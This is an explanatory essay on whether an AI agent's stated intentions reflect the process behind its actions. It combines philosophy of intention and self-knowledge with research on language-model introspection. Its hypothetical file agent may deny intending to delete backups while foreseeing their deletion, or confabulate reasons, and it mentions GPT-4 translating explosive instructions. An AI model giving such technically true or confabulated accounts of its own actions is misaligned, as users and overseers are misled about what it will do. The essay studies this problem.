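# Whether a learned agent's stated intentions match the process that produces its actions

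## What it means for a stated intention to match a decision process

Systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly edit files, send messages and run commands as well as talk. If asked what it is about to do, or why it did something, such a system will give a fluent answer. It is an open question whether that answer depends on the computation that produces the action (the decision process) or only sounds as if it did. Fluency is poor evidence of such dependence, since the models learned to write from text full of people explaining themselves. Philosophers have long argued over the human version of this question, under the headings of intention, self-knowledge and introspection. Experiments on models are only a few years old, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed.

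Suppose a company uses a learned agent, one whose way of choosing actions comes from training, to look after the files on its server. The agent can list folders, move files and delete them. A user asks whether it intends to delete the old backups, and it answers no. An hour later the disk is nearly full, and the agent either deletes the backups or leaves them alone.

Whether the agent deletes the backups doesn't settle whether its "no" was a good answer. If it deletes them, the "no" may have been false, or it may have been true at the time and the agent changed its plan when the disk filled up. If it leaves them alone, the "no" may have come from the same process that kept the backups safe, or it may just be what nearly any assistant would tell a user who sounds worried about them.

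It also matters what the agent is reporting, because ordinary questions mix several kinds of report. "I'm not going to delete them" reports a present intention. "If the disk filled up, I would delete the oldest ones" is a forecast, which can be correct even if the agent hasn't yet decided what it would do. After a deletion, "I was trying to free up space" reports the purpose of a past act, while "I did it because a log file called them stale" is a claim about its cause. The purpose and the cause can easily differ. For example, the agent may have been trying to free up space all along, but chose the backups over another large folder because of a stray word in a log. An honest account of its purpose would then omit what caused it to choose the backups.

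### Intention as a role

Most philosophers since the 1980s have explained intention by what it does. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, started from the observation that people settle in advance what they will do and then let the plan guide them. Desires work differently. Someone who knows there is time for only one can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but intending both would be a mistake, because intentions have to fit together into a plan that could be carried out if the person's beliefs are true. Bratman's later book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), describes intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes" that we tend to keep without reconsidering and that we use in reasoning about means.

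In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman lists what a plan does: it settles a question about the future, poses the problem of how to carry it out, filters out solutions that conflict with it, and guides action. This list doesn't mention consciousness or a human brain. Bratman, Israel and Pollack had already applied the idea to the design of artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), where a plan usefully limits how much more reasoning the agent must do.

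If the file agent intends to keep the backups, that intention should shape its later reasoning as well as its answer. When the disk fills, it should look for space elsewhere and not consider deleting the backups unless something prompts it to reconsider. An agent that decides from scratch at every step whether to keep the backups might never delete any and still have no intention, in Bratman's sense, to keep them.

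### A definition that does not rely on what the agent says

Bratman's role suits intentions for the future. For the purpose behind an act there is a more exact tool, which compares what the agent did with what it would have done had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, worked it out in causal models, which are sets of equations stating how each variable depends on others. They assume an agent that maximises expected utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the definition and applied it to trained systems. Leaving aside some refinements, an agent that does $a$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if, for some alternative action $a'$,

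$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)] \le \mathbb{E}[U(a';\, Y \leftarrow Y_a)]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The left side is the expected utility of $a$. The right side is the expected utility of $a'$ when the outcomes in $Y$ are held at the values that $a$ would have given them. In words: once those outcomes are safe, the agent has no reason left to prefer $a$. The clause about smaller sets keeps side effects from riding along. If a larger set contains the outcome and meets both conditions, the outcome counts as intended too, which takes care of acts done for several reasons at once.

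Suppose the agent deletes the backups. To the agent, freeing the space is worth 10, losing the backups is worth −2, and doing nothing is worth 0, so deleting is worth 8. If the space would be freed whatever the agent did, doing nothing would be worth 10, more than deleting, so the agent intended to free the space. Now suppose the backups would be gone whatever the agent did. If they were filling the disk, their absence would free the space and doing nothing would be worth 8, the same as deleting, so the agent intended to delete them as a means. If the disk was instead full of temporary files in the same folder as the backups, and the agent emptied the whole folder, the absence of the backups would free almost nothing. Doing nothing would then be worth about −2, less than deleting, so losing the backups was a side effect.

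Under this narrow reading of intent, an agent that plans to empty the folder, and knows the backups are in it, can truthfully say that it does not intend to delete them. A user who wanted to know whether the backups were safe would not learn from this answer that they are about to be deleted. Ward and colleagues chose this reading deliberately. Lawyers call it direct intent, as opposed to indirect intent, which also covers near-certain side effects. It is therefore better to ask an agent what it expects to happen as well as what it intends.

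What an agent intends also depends on which alternative its action is compared with. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is another job with the same pay, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, the answer to "Why did you delete the files?" can depend on whether the agent's alternative was to do nothing or to move the files to another disk.

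Nobody can look up a trained model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs only behaviour. Experimenters guarantee an outcome and observe whether the agent changes its behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the outcome counts as intended. One game-playing agent had learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It kept running to the end even when experimenters put the coin in front of it, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. For GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the test uses ordinary prompts. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model urged them to call the emergency services. It recommended the aspirin once it was told that an ambulance was already coming, so getting the user to seek help counts as intended.

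The behavioural version provably agrees with the utility version only for an agent that responds optimally to every change and switches course only for a strict gain. Language models meet these conditions roughly at best. In one of the paper's own cases, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Telling the file agent "the space is already free" could likewise change more than one thing. Still, the test gives a way to judge an agent's intention without relying on the agent's own testimony, which is necessary for checking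 whether that testimony is accurate.

### How a language model answers and acts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The model computes the probabilities through a stack of layers, and the numbers these layers produce for a particular input are called activations. Researchers can read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one piece of information, or alter them by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does. Fine-tuning changes a model more permanently by training it further on a narrower set of examples, which adjusts the weights it uses on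 every input. Many current models also write reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An agent is a language model together with software that carries out the commands it writes.

The same network thus produces the "no" and the later delete command, but at different steps and from different text. The transcript carries over, and later steps can use activations computed at earlier tokens. But no part of the network is designed to store intentions. Whether anything in the network plays the role Bratman described is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models, or between tasks for the same model.

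### Four routes to a correct "no"

Suppose the agent answers no and leaves the backups alone. There are at least four ways in which that could have come about.

The agent might have read the answer from the internal state that drives its behaviour, which had already determined that it would keep the backups. This is closest to what philosophers call inner sense, a kind of perception of one's own mind.

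When asked what it will do, the agent might rerun the process that would choose the action ("the disk is half empty and the policy is to keep thirty days, so no") and report the result. It doesn't need a stored decision to do this.

An agent that says it won't do something, and then doesn't do it, might have committed itself by answering. In that case, it had settled nothing before the question came, said no for whatever reason, and then acted accordingly because the "no" was in the transcript. David Velleman, a philosopher of action, built a theory of human intention on this pattern, in which intentions are expectations that bring about their own fulfilment. Bratman objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that people also expect to trip over a step without being motivated to trip. Only some of people's predictions commit them to acting as predicted, and the same may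 hold for agents.

The agent might instead have applied a general theory, reasoning that careful assistants do not delete backups without asking and that it is a careful assistant, so the answer is no. Some philosophers think people gain much of their self-knowledge this way, interpreting themselves much as they interpret others. When the theory is wrong about the particular case, the result is confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation not drawn from the real cause.

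All four routes look the same from outside, because the agent is asked the same question, gives the same one-word answer and leaves the folder untouched. Asking again won't distinguish them, and neither will a long record of correct answers, if the circumstances stay ordinary. Researchers can distinguish them by intervening. The table gives the behaviour to expect from an agent that uses only one route, under three changes that a researcher might make to the original case.

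| Route | A stored decision to keep the backups becomes a decision to delete them, before the question | The "no" in the transcript becomes a "yes", before the agent acts | Training gives the agent an odd habit of deleting backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Says yes, deletes | Keeps them | Says yes, deletes |
| Recomputing | Says no, deletes | Keeps them | Says yes, deletes |
| Committing | Says no, keeps them | Deletes | Says no, keeps them |
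| General theory | Says no, deletes | Keeps them | Says no, deletes |

Real agents are surely messier than this. An agent might commit itself on small matters and theorise about large ones, and an agent with a general theory could learn of its own odd habit from old transcripts. Reading and recomputing are the hardest pair to tell apart, because steering rarely changes only the stored decision. It may also change any fresh computation, so the agent could answer "yes" whether it is reading or recomputing. Bratman's remark that people sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options suggests a cleaner test. Suppose an agent picks one of two equally good backup sets to discard and, before the choice appears anywhere in its text, is asked which it picked. If the pick was arbitrary, a fresh computation could do no better than chance, while an agent that reads its state would answer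 correctly.

The routes also differ in what they are good for. A committed agent is in one way the most useful, because it protects the backups as a result of saying it will, but a user can't learn anything from its answer about any earlier plan. An agent that answers from a good theory of how assistants behave will be right about ordinary cases but wrong about the very cases a worried user has in mind.

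### Criteria for a report from the inside

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to demonstrate what the paper calls introspective awareness. Two of these are that the description must be accurate and that it must be grounded, which means that it causally depends on the state described and would have been different had the state been different. If a model correctly describes itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) because training taught it the phrase, its description is accurate but not grounded. Of the four routes, only reading makes a report grounded in a present intention. Recomputing tracks how the agent is disposed to choose, and in the committing case the act depends on the report.

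Lindsey's internality criterion requires that a model's state influence its description of that state inside the model, not through text the model has already produced. Lindsey's example of a failure is a model that notices it has been jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its rules) because its earlier replies look strange. The file agent would also fail if it answered "yes, I intend to delete them" after seeing in its log that it had already queued the command. The answer would be correct and useful, but anyone who read the log could have given it.

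The hardest criterion is metacognitive representation, which requires a model to register its own state before reporting it. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever makes it say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is accurate and grounded, and the influence was internal, but the model registered nothing about its own state before the word came out. Stimulating the word "delete" in the file agent could produce a convincing confession in the same way. Lindsey therefore asks questions that the stimulated word cannot answer, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thought, but grants that the resulting experiments, which plant known concepts in a model's activations, give only indirect evidence on this criterion.

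Others doubt that questions alone could ever be enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) distinguishes between a report that merely results from an altered state and one in which part of the computation reads that state and represents it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) give the example of a trivial rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would detect interference reliably and through a direct internal cause, but without the kind of monitoring people mean by introspection. They conclude that behavioural evidence has to be paired with evidence about the model's internal organisation.

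How much the fourth criterion matters depends on why one is asking. If the agent's "no" reliably turned into "yes" whenever its plans changed, the user could rely on it even if a trivial rule produced it, just as a smoke alarm is useful without a concept of fire. The criterion is relevant to whether the agent knows its own intentions, and it may also be relevant to how far the reliability extends, since a narrow mechanism that works for one sort of question could fail on another.

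### The outsider's view

Another standard compares the agent with somebody else. Philosophers say a person has privileged access to a state when they can know it in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as its example. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to judge from your face or your words.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, deliberately do without this. On their "lightweight" definition a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. The definition does exclude something. When Google's Gemini model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, it said that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing; the likeliest source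 was human writers' accounts of their work. But the definition lets in a model that judged its sampling temperature to be low because its recent answers had been consistent and unadventurous. The temperature shaped the text and the text shaped the verdict, so the causal link was there. (The same report fails Lindsey's internality criterion, for the same reason.)

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a correct report caused by an internal state is not necessarily introspection. In their example, someone takes a sleeper's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. The sleeper correctly says, "I have a fever", and the fever caused the statement, but nobody would call that introspection. Their own definition requires a process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process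 that uses the same or less computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The process can be imperfect and still meet this standard, but the models did not meet it in their experiments on sampling temperature.

Their case for the stricter definition is strong and largely practical. If an outsider with the same log could predict the deletion just as well, then asking the agent adds nothing that a second model reading the log could not supply. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova makes a more fundamental objection to the lightweight view. She argues that current models lack a persisting subject whose states the reports could be about, and that reports based on public text could as easily concern some other system. That may well count against calling the reports self-knowledge, but it doesn't address the simpler question of whether the agent's "no"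 would have changed if its plan had been different.

Privileged access and grounding are separate properties. If an agent writes its plan in its reasoning text and then reports it faithfully, the report is grounded, but the agent has no advantage over anyone else who can read that text. Singh and colleagues treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They define it slightly differently, requiring the report to depend on internal states in a way that no one could recover from the input alone.

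Much also depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. Song and colleagues allow a third party to prompt the model too. If that includes running a copy of the file agent on a full disk, then an agent that answers by recomputing has an advantage only where its internal rehearsal takes less computation than the real run. If the outsider has only past transcripts, the same agent could easily do better.

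## The thesis that deciding whether to act answers whether one intends to

Other people have to work out what you intend from what you say and do, but you can usually just answer. Suppose a friend asks whether you intend to go to a dinner party on Saturday. You'll think about who else is coming, how far away it is, and whether you promised to go. You probably won't review your recent behaviour, and if you look inward for an intention, you may not find much. Once you have decided whether to go, you seem to have also settled whether you intend to.

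Philosophers call this transparency, because you seem to look through a question about your mind to a question about the world. The idea comes from a 1982 remark about belief by Gareth Evans, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003). Evans observed that when people report their beliefs, their eyes are "so to speak, or occasionally literally, directed outward". If someone asked him whether he thought there was going to be a third world war, he would attend to exactly the same things, such as governments and armies, as if they had asked whether there would be one.

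Byrne (2011), in *Transparency, Belief, Intention*, points out that Evans did not say how anyone gets from "there will be a war" to "I believe there will be a war". Byrne wants an account of that step to explain both privileged access and peculiar access. Privileged access means that people are more often right about their own minds than about other people's. Peculiar access means that they have a way of finding out about their own minds that doesn't work on anyone else's. Finding out what you believe by thinking about the world would at least be peculiar in this sense, since thinking hard about the chances of war won't tell you whether your neighbour expects one.

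For belief, the one obvious outward question is whether the thing believed is true. When the idea is extended to intention, there are at least two such questions. "Shall I go?" calls for a decision, and "Will I go?" is a factual question about the future. Richard Moran based his account on the first and Alex Byrne based his on the second, and the two accounts face different problems.

### Moran: the attitude is yours to make up

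On Moran's account, you answer the question "Do I intend to go?" by answering "Am I to go?" You do that by weighing reasons for going, without consulting evidence about yourself. Your conclusion is a decision, and in deciding to go you form the intention to go, so you can report it without any further step. If you tell a friend and she is surprised, she can ask why you would want to go, but it would be odd for her to ask for evidence that you intend to.

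It isn't obvious why considering the merits of a party should tell you anything about yourself, since those merits are not facts about your psychology. Moran's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out for the case of belief, is that nobody could reason without the right to assume that their reasoning shapes their attitudes. Someone who weighed up the party and then waited to see what she had ended up intending would hardly be deliberating. People do reason, so they have that right, and it entitles them to answer questions about their attitudes by considering the reasons for those attitudes. The entitlement comes from being responsible for the attitude rather than from observing it well. Moran thinks that a person who could learn of her own attitudes only by interpreting herself would be alienated from them.

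Some critics find this too demanding. Lucy O'Brien argues, as the same entry reports, that thinking about geopolitics could justify you in saying that you expect a war only if you recognised your reasons for expecting one as evidence that you do expect it. You would have to understand how deliberation works, and ordinary people seem able to say what they believe without that understanding.

Byrne objects that Moran generalises from a narrow set of cases. Often you have already made up your mind. If you accepted an invitation a month ago and a friend asks whether you're going, you recall that you are. Matthew Boyle defends Moran by arguing that anyone who can make assertions with understanding must be able to know her beliefs by making up her mind, so this sort of self-knowledge is fundamental. Byrne replies that it may be a special case of a more general ability to say what one believes,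 which also covers facts one merely remembers, and that the general ability may be the fundamental one.

The problem most specific to intention is that people don't always intend what they have most reason to do. A man can intend to have another drink while knowing that he shouldn't, and he seems to know that he intends it. Moran replies that people don't speak with first-person authority about such attitudes. Way (2007), in *Self-knowledge and the Limits of Transparency*, doubts this, but bases his main objection on choices that aren't irrational. In an example of Bratman's, a driver has to take either Route 101 or Route 208 to San Francisco, and the two are equally good. He settles on the 101 and knows that he intends to take it. But he can't have learned this by considering whether to take the 101. The reasons support the 208 just as well, so if they were enough to show that he intended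 to take one road, they would also show that he intended to take the other.

This problem affects belief less. If you have equal reason to think that the number of students on campus is odd and that it is even, you should believe neither, so you can still tell from the reasons what you believe. The driver can't suspend judgement in the same way and still get to San Francisco. Way concludes that Moran's method works only if the reasons always single out one attitude, which is controversial for belief and clearly false for intention.

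Way treats "whether to take the 101" as a question about what the reasons require. Moran sometimes writes as if he meant this, but he also says that practical reflection ends in an actual intention, not a verdict about what would be best. On that reading, the driver does have an answer to the question, because he has picked the 101. This avoids the difficulty but gives up part of Moran's original picture, since the driver's knowledge now comes from his decision and not from the reasons he considered. If he forgot which road he had picked, he could not find out by going over all the reasons again.

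### Anscombe: knowledge without observation

Byrne starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's observation in *Intention* (1957) that people express an intention by saying what they are going to do. "I am going for a walk" normally expresses an intention. "I am going to be sick" has the same grammar but is normally a prediction. Some sentences can be either. In one of her examples, a student says "I am going to fail this exam", a friend answers that surely he isn't that bad at the subject, and the student explains that he was announcing a plan.

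The walk and the sickness differ in how the speaker knows about them. The queasy person is relying on how her stomach feels, while the walker isn't relying on any signs. Anscombe held, more generally, that people know what they are intentionally doing without observation. One of her examples is a man pumping water into a cistern who also happens to click out a rhythm with the pump handle. He knows that he is pumping without having to watch himself. If he discovers the rhythm only by hearing it, he wasn't clicking it out intentionally.

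Anscombe did not deny that the man at the pump has to look at what he is doing in order to do it properly, even though he knows without observation what he is doing. She also would not have said that everything that follows from such knowledge is itself known without observation. Byrne gives the example of intending to paint a wall yellow tomorrow. You can know without observation that you will paint it, and it follows that there will be a wall tomorrow, but Anscombe would not have said that you know without observation that the wall will be there. Byrne suggests reading "without observation" as "not resting on evidence", and he uses this idea to repair his own account of intention.

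### Byrne: from "I will" to "I intend to"

Byrne treats the step that Evans left out as an inference from a single premise. For belief it runs as follows, and he takes its name, the doxastic schema, from André Gallois:

$$\frac{p}{\text{I believe that } p}$$

As an ordinary argument, the inference from a fact to one's own belief in it is hopeless. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a review essay on Byrne's later book, calls it "epistemically terrible", because a fact is generally very thin evidence that a particular person believes it. There are countless facts that nobody has ever thought about.

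Byrne's defence is that anyone who makes the inference will be right. To infer something from a premise, you have to believe the premise, so if you infer "I believe there will be a war" from "there will be a war", you do believe there will be a war. The premise needn't be true, or even sensible. If a fortune-teller has persuaded you that you will meet a beautiful stranger, you can still correctly conclude that you believe it. Byrne calls the schema strongly self-verifying for this reason. Inference takes a moment, so in principle the belief could vanish before you reached the conclusion, but he thinks this can safely be ignored. The parallel inference from "there will be a war" to "André believes there will be a war" can be wrong, because you can believe the premise when André doesn't. This would explain why the method works only on oneself.

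Byrne claims that people do find out what they believe in this way, and that the obvious objections to calling the result knowledge fail. He doesn't say he has proved that the result is knowledge, and a conclusion can be true without being knowledge.

The protection is also quite specific to belief, because reasoning from a premise guarantees that you believe it but very little else about your mind. From "there will be a war" you could just as easily infer "I know that there will be a war", and you would be wrong whenever your belief fell short of knowledge.

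For intention, Byrne first considers an inference from "going is the best option" to "I intend to go". It fails for much the same reasons as the evaluative reading of Moran. Someone overcome with listlessness may think there is everything to be said for the party and still not intend to go. Someone making a drink may intend to pour the vodka before the orange juice without thinking it the better order. Byrne proposes this instead, with $\phi$ standing for any action:

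$$\frac{\text{I will } \phi}{\text{I intend to } \phi}$$

Byrne calls it the bouletic schema, from the Greek for "to will". He argues that you don't infer that you'll go to the party from your intention to go, though it is natural to suppose that you do, which is why the schema's direction looks backwards at first. An observer who knew how often you had failed to do what you intended would hesitate to conclude that you'll go merely because you intend to, but you don't hesitate, even though you know your record too.

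Without some restriction, the schema would lead people to false conclusions about what they intend. The queasy person would conclude that she intends to be sick. A marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down her sneakers would conclude that she intends to wear them down, and a bomber pilot who expects his raid on a factory to kill civilians would conclude that he intends to kill them. Changing the premise to "I will *intentionally* $\phi$" doesn't help much, because it may already rely on the notion of intention, and because people can intend to do things unintentionally. Byrne imagines somebody who wants to trip without tripping on purpose, and so walks along looking up at the sky.

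Byrne takes his repair from Anscombe. You don't conclude that you intend to do something if you think your belief that you will do it rests on good evidence. The queasy person's belief and the runner's belief about her sneakers rest on such evidence, but the walker's belief about her walk doesn't. To apply the restriction, you have to know something about your own beliefs and what they rest on, but Byrne has already explained how you know what you believe.

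Byrne says that the schema for intention "practically" verifies itself, meaning that someone who follows it and observes the restriction will mostly be right. This is a much weaker property than the self-verification of the schema for belief. If you reason from "I will go", it follows that you believe you will go, but not that you intend to. Like the inference to "I know", the schema needs a further fact that the reasoning does not supply, namely that whenever people have a belief about their own future conduct that doesn't rest on evidence, there is an intention behind it.

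That is a substantial claim about people, and it seems to have exceptions. Paul (2015), in *The Transparency of Intention*, argues that neither Moran nor Byrne has explained how people know their intentions. One of her objections, recorded in a handout from an MIT seminar on self-knowledge (2015), concerns an anxious person who is convinced, without evidence, that she is about to trip and fall. She doesn't intend to fall, but the restricted schema lets her conclude that she does. Similarly, someone who has often been late might lose track of that evidence, stay convinced that she'll be late again, and conclude that she intends to be.

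Paul also suspects that the restriction is circular. On Paul's account, the runner's evidence that she will wear down her sneakers is her intention to run, together with the fact that running wears out shoes. To recognise this as evidence, she must already know what she intends and what she doesn't, which the schema was supposed to tell her. Byrne's description of the case suggests a reply. He says the runner knows about the sneakers because she knows that she *will* be wearing them when she runs, and she can reason from that without thinking about her intentions. I think a case where evidence and intention agree is harder for him.

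Someone who has had coffee at eight every morning for years has excellent evidence that she will have it tomorrow, and she also intends to. To get the right answer from the schema, she has to work out whether her belief that she will have coffee rests on the evidence or on the intention, and she can't do that by thinking about coffee.

### Boyle's complaint, and ways of doing without the inference

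Boyle (2011), in *Transparent Self-Knowledge*, a companion piece to Byrne's paper, argues that any inferential account faces a basic difficulty. The difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the inference would look unreasonable to the person making it, even if it reliably gave true results. If asked why the coming of a war supports the conclusion that she believes one is coming, she would have no answer, because she can see that wars don't depend on her opinions.

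The same complaint applies to intention. A person who reasons "I will go, so I intend to go" does so even though she knows she will do many things without intending to. She could strengthen the argument by adding a premise: "I'm sure I'll go, and I have no evidence for it, so I must have decided to." But then she is reasoning from a fact about her own state of mind, and the account was attractive because it had her look outward at the world instead.

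Byrne replies that people already use this method, and that without a compelling objection we should assume it gives them knowledge. How good this reply is depends on whether knowledge requires reasons that the knower can appreciate, a dispute that extends well beyond self-knowledge. Markos Valaris raises a separate objection that does not depend on that dispute. Genuine inferences also work from suppositions. If you suppose that it will rain tomorrow, you can conclude within the supposition that the streets will be wet, but you can't conclude that you believe it will rain. Similarly, supposing that you will be in Paris on Monday gives you no reason, within the supposition, to think that you intend to be there. So the way people answer Evans's question doesn't work like ordinary inference.

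Boyle himself holds that someone who consciously believes that there will be a war is already tacitly aware of believing it, and that reflection only makes this awareness explicit, without a step from one fact to another. He connects this with a distinction between knowing oneself as an agent and knowing oneself as a patient, someone to whom things like itches merely happen.

Kieran Setiya independently reached a view close to Byrne's, but he too leaves out the inference. Setiya treats an intention as a kind of belief about what one is doing or going to do. If he is right, the thought "I am going to the party, because I promised" may already be the intention, so you don't need to infer one from the other. The reasons in such a thought might also help to exclude side effects. Paul doubts this, according to the MIT handout, because the runner's reason to run is also a reason to do what wears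 down her sneakers. Setiya could deal with the person who is sure she'll trip by requiring that she has made up her mind to trip. But then she needs to know whether she has made up her mind, and it isn't clear how she could find that out by looking outward.

Antonia Peacocke removes the step in another way. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* starts from the problem of how any move from "p" to "I believe that p" could be justified, and proposes that a single mental act can be both the judgement that p and the self-attribution of the belief. *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do* (Peacocke 2018) extends this to intention. When you decide to go while answering whether you intend to, your decision can also be your self-attribution of the intention.

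This leaves the question of how you know that you made a decision. A parent who thinks "my son will never be good at math" can wonder whether that was a real judgement or only a passing possibility, and "I'll quit tomorrow" could be just as ambiguous. Peacocke's answer, which resembles Anscombe's account of the man at the pump, is that people can control which attitude they take up in conscious thought. When they do so intentionally, they know which attitude it is because they know what they are intentionally doing.

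Peacocke also gives a reason to doubt that intentions are beliefs. It is absurd to assert "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. She looks for a matching absurdity about intention, but none of the five kinds of candidate she examines shares all the key features. This fits the earlier examples, since a runner can sensibly say "I'll wear down my sneakers, but I don't intend to".

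### Paul: from deciding to intending

Paul's most telling objection to Byrne and Setiya draws on what people say when they are unsure of themselves. "I intend to get gas on my way home, although I might forget" is an ordinary remark, and the speaker says "I intend to" precisely because she isn't willing to say flatly that she will. By contrast, someone who says "I believe the shop is open" is usually still making a claim about the shop, only with less confidence. The driver is saying only what she has in mind, and makes not even a tentative claim that she'll get gas. If people are most likely to report an intention when they would not assert "I will", then "I will" can't be the premise from which they generally learn of the intention.

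Byrne can reply that he relies only on paradigm cases, like the dinner party, in which people do believe they will do what they intend. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how the driver knows what she intends, and her knowledge seems to be of the same kind. Weakening the premise creates other problems. People usually believe "I'll probably get gas" on evidence, such as how past errands have gone, and the restriction would then block the inference. "I'll get gas unless I forget" would lead the driver to conclude that she intends to get gas unless she forgets, when she just intends to get gas. Setiya has more recently put his view in terms of increased confidence instead of outright belief. This suits these cases better, though it is less obvious how someone could infer an intention from a rise in confidence.

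Paul agrees with Byrne that a theory of self-knowledge should not posit a special inner sense if it can avoid it. Her alternative begins with the difference between a decision and an intention. A decision is an event at a particular time, while an intention is a standing state that shapes what a person later thinks and does. On Paul's view, when you think to yourself, "Right, I'll go," the thought makes the commitment it expresses, just as saying "I promise" makes a promise. It doesn't report a separate decision. Because deciding to do something is the normal way of coming to intend it, you can then take yourself to intend to go.

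Paul presents this as a kind of theorising about oneself, in the tradition of Gilbert Ryle, who held that people learn about their own minds in broadly the way they learn about others'. Your advantage over your friend is that normally only you are in a position to know that the decision occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes an earlier version of her view differently, as holding that the decision itself makes it rational for you to say you intend to go. On either version, the cases that troubled Moran and Byrne are straightforward, because the driver in Bratman's example has decided to take the 101, the drinker has decided to have another drink, and the driver who might forget has still decided to stop for gas.

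A natural objection is that Paul replaces the question of how you know what you intend with the question of how you know that you have decided. She can answer that such a decision is a conscious act, and that sincerely taking yourself to be settling the matter is a large part of settling it. Her account requires that some conscious thoughts of this sort are decisions, which Peter Carruthers doubts.

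Another reply is that a decision can fail to produce an intention. In one of Paul's examples, a woman decides to end an affair, but her feelings are so strongly against it that she arguably never intends to end it. Paul accepts this and claims only that deciding to do something is normally enough for intending to do it. A long history of ignoring one's own decisions can outweigh the evidence of a new one, so someone who has decided to give up smoking forty times should perhaps be cautious about saying that she intends to. Paul adds that a decision is still a better guide to intention than a judgement is to belief. If a person decides to do something and then doesn't, she has often just changed her mind, which she may do without any new evidence. Someone who sincerely judges something true and then acts as if it were false usually can't explain herself so easily, and it becomes doubtful that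 she ever believed it.

### What "settles" can mean

Moran, Byrne, Peacocke and Paul disagree about what entitles you to say "I intend to go", but in the dinner-party case they all start from the same event, which is your deciding to go. The objections leave that much standing. They do defeat the thesis if "settling whether to go" means judging that going would be best, because of the drinker and the driver with two equally good roads. They also defeat it if settling means concluding that you will in fact go, because of side effects, groundless fears and the person who may forget to buy gas. The defensible reading is that you settle the question by deciding:

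> If a person treats it as up to her whether to do something and decides to do it, she normally comes to intend it by deciding. She can then know that she intends it without first finding evidence of an existing intention.

Peacocke and Paul could both accept this, though they differ over whether the decision already contains knowledge of the intention or is the ground for it. On both accounts, the decision produces the intention that the person then reports, so her answer can be correct even if she did not have that intention a moment earlier.

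The thesis covers intentions that a person forms, or forms again, while answering. It applies whether or not she thinks the option is best or is confident she will carry it out. It doesn't cover intentions that arise from habit without a decision, although she may know of them in other ways. It also doesn't cover what caused her decision or whether she will still act on it later. If she had already decided last week, she may form a new intention by deciding again without learning what the old one was.

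## Where the thesis stops, and what it requires of a learned agent

The thesis that you settle what you intend by deciding covers only what you intend as you answer. Suppose a canvasser asks whether you intend to vote in the next election. If she is asking about your intention now, you can decide on the doorstep to vote and then truthfully say yes. But she may be asking what you intended before she rang the bell, and deciding now can't make "yes" the right answer to that. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, use a similar question to bring out this ambiguity, which also affects questions about belief.

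### The intention that was already there

Shah and Velleman describe a way to find out what you already believe. You ask yourself the question and see what you are inclined to answer straight away, without reasoning about it, because reasoning could change the belief you are trying to detect. The result is only evidence of what you believe, since a first thought can be misleading.

Transparency accounts don't use the question in this way. *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* objects that looking outward produces a fresh judgement you can report, but doesn't explain how you know the judgements you had already made. Adding a rule to consider the matter without drawing new conclusions doesn't help because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, you couldn't follow it unless you already knew which conclusions you had drawn. Defenders can accept this limit and fairly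 reply that these accounts were meant to explain how people could have a method that works only on their own minds, and a method can do that without reaching old beliefs.

The limit is probably tighter for intention than for belief. If the evidence clearly favours one answer, judging the matter again will usually give the same result, but for many decisions the reasons don't clearly favour one option. If Bratman's driver forgot which road he had picked and decided again, he could easily choose the other one. He would then sincerely report an intention he didn't have an hour earlier.

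### What led to the decision

Knowing what you have decided is also different from knowing what made you decide it. In *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, Shepherd imagines a father, Dan, with one ice cream sandwich and two children. Dan tells himself that he will give it to the more deserving child, pictures his daughter's joy, and gives it to her. People who know him could have predicted this, because he favours her. If he later says he chose her because she deserved it, he is confabulating, but he was still right that he had decided to give it to her.

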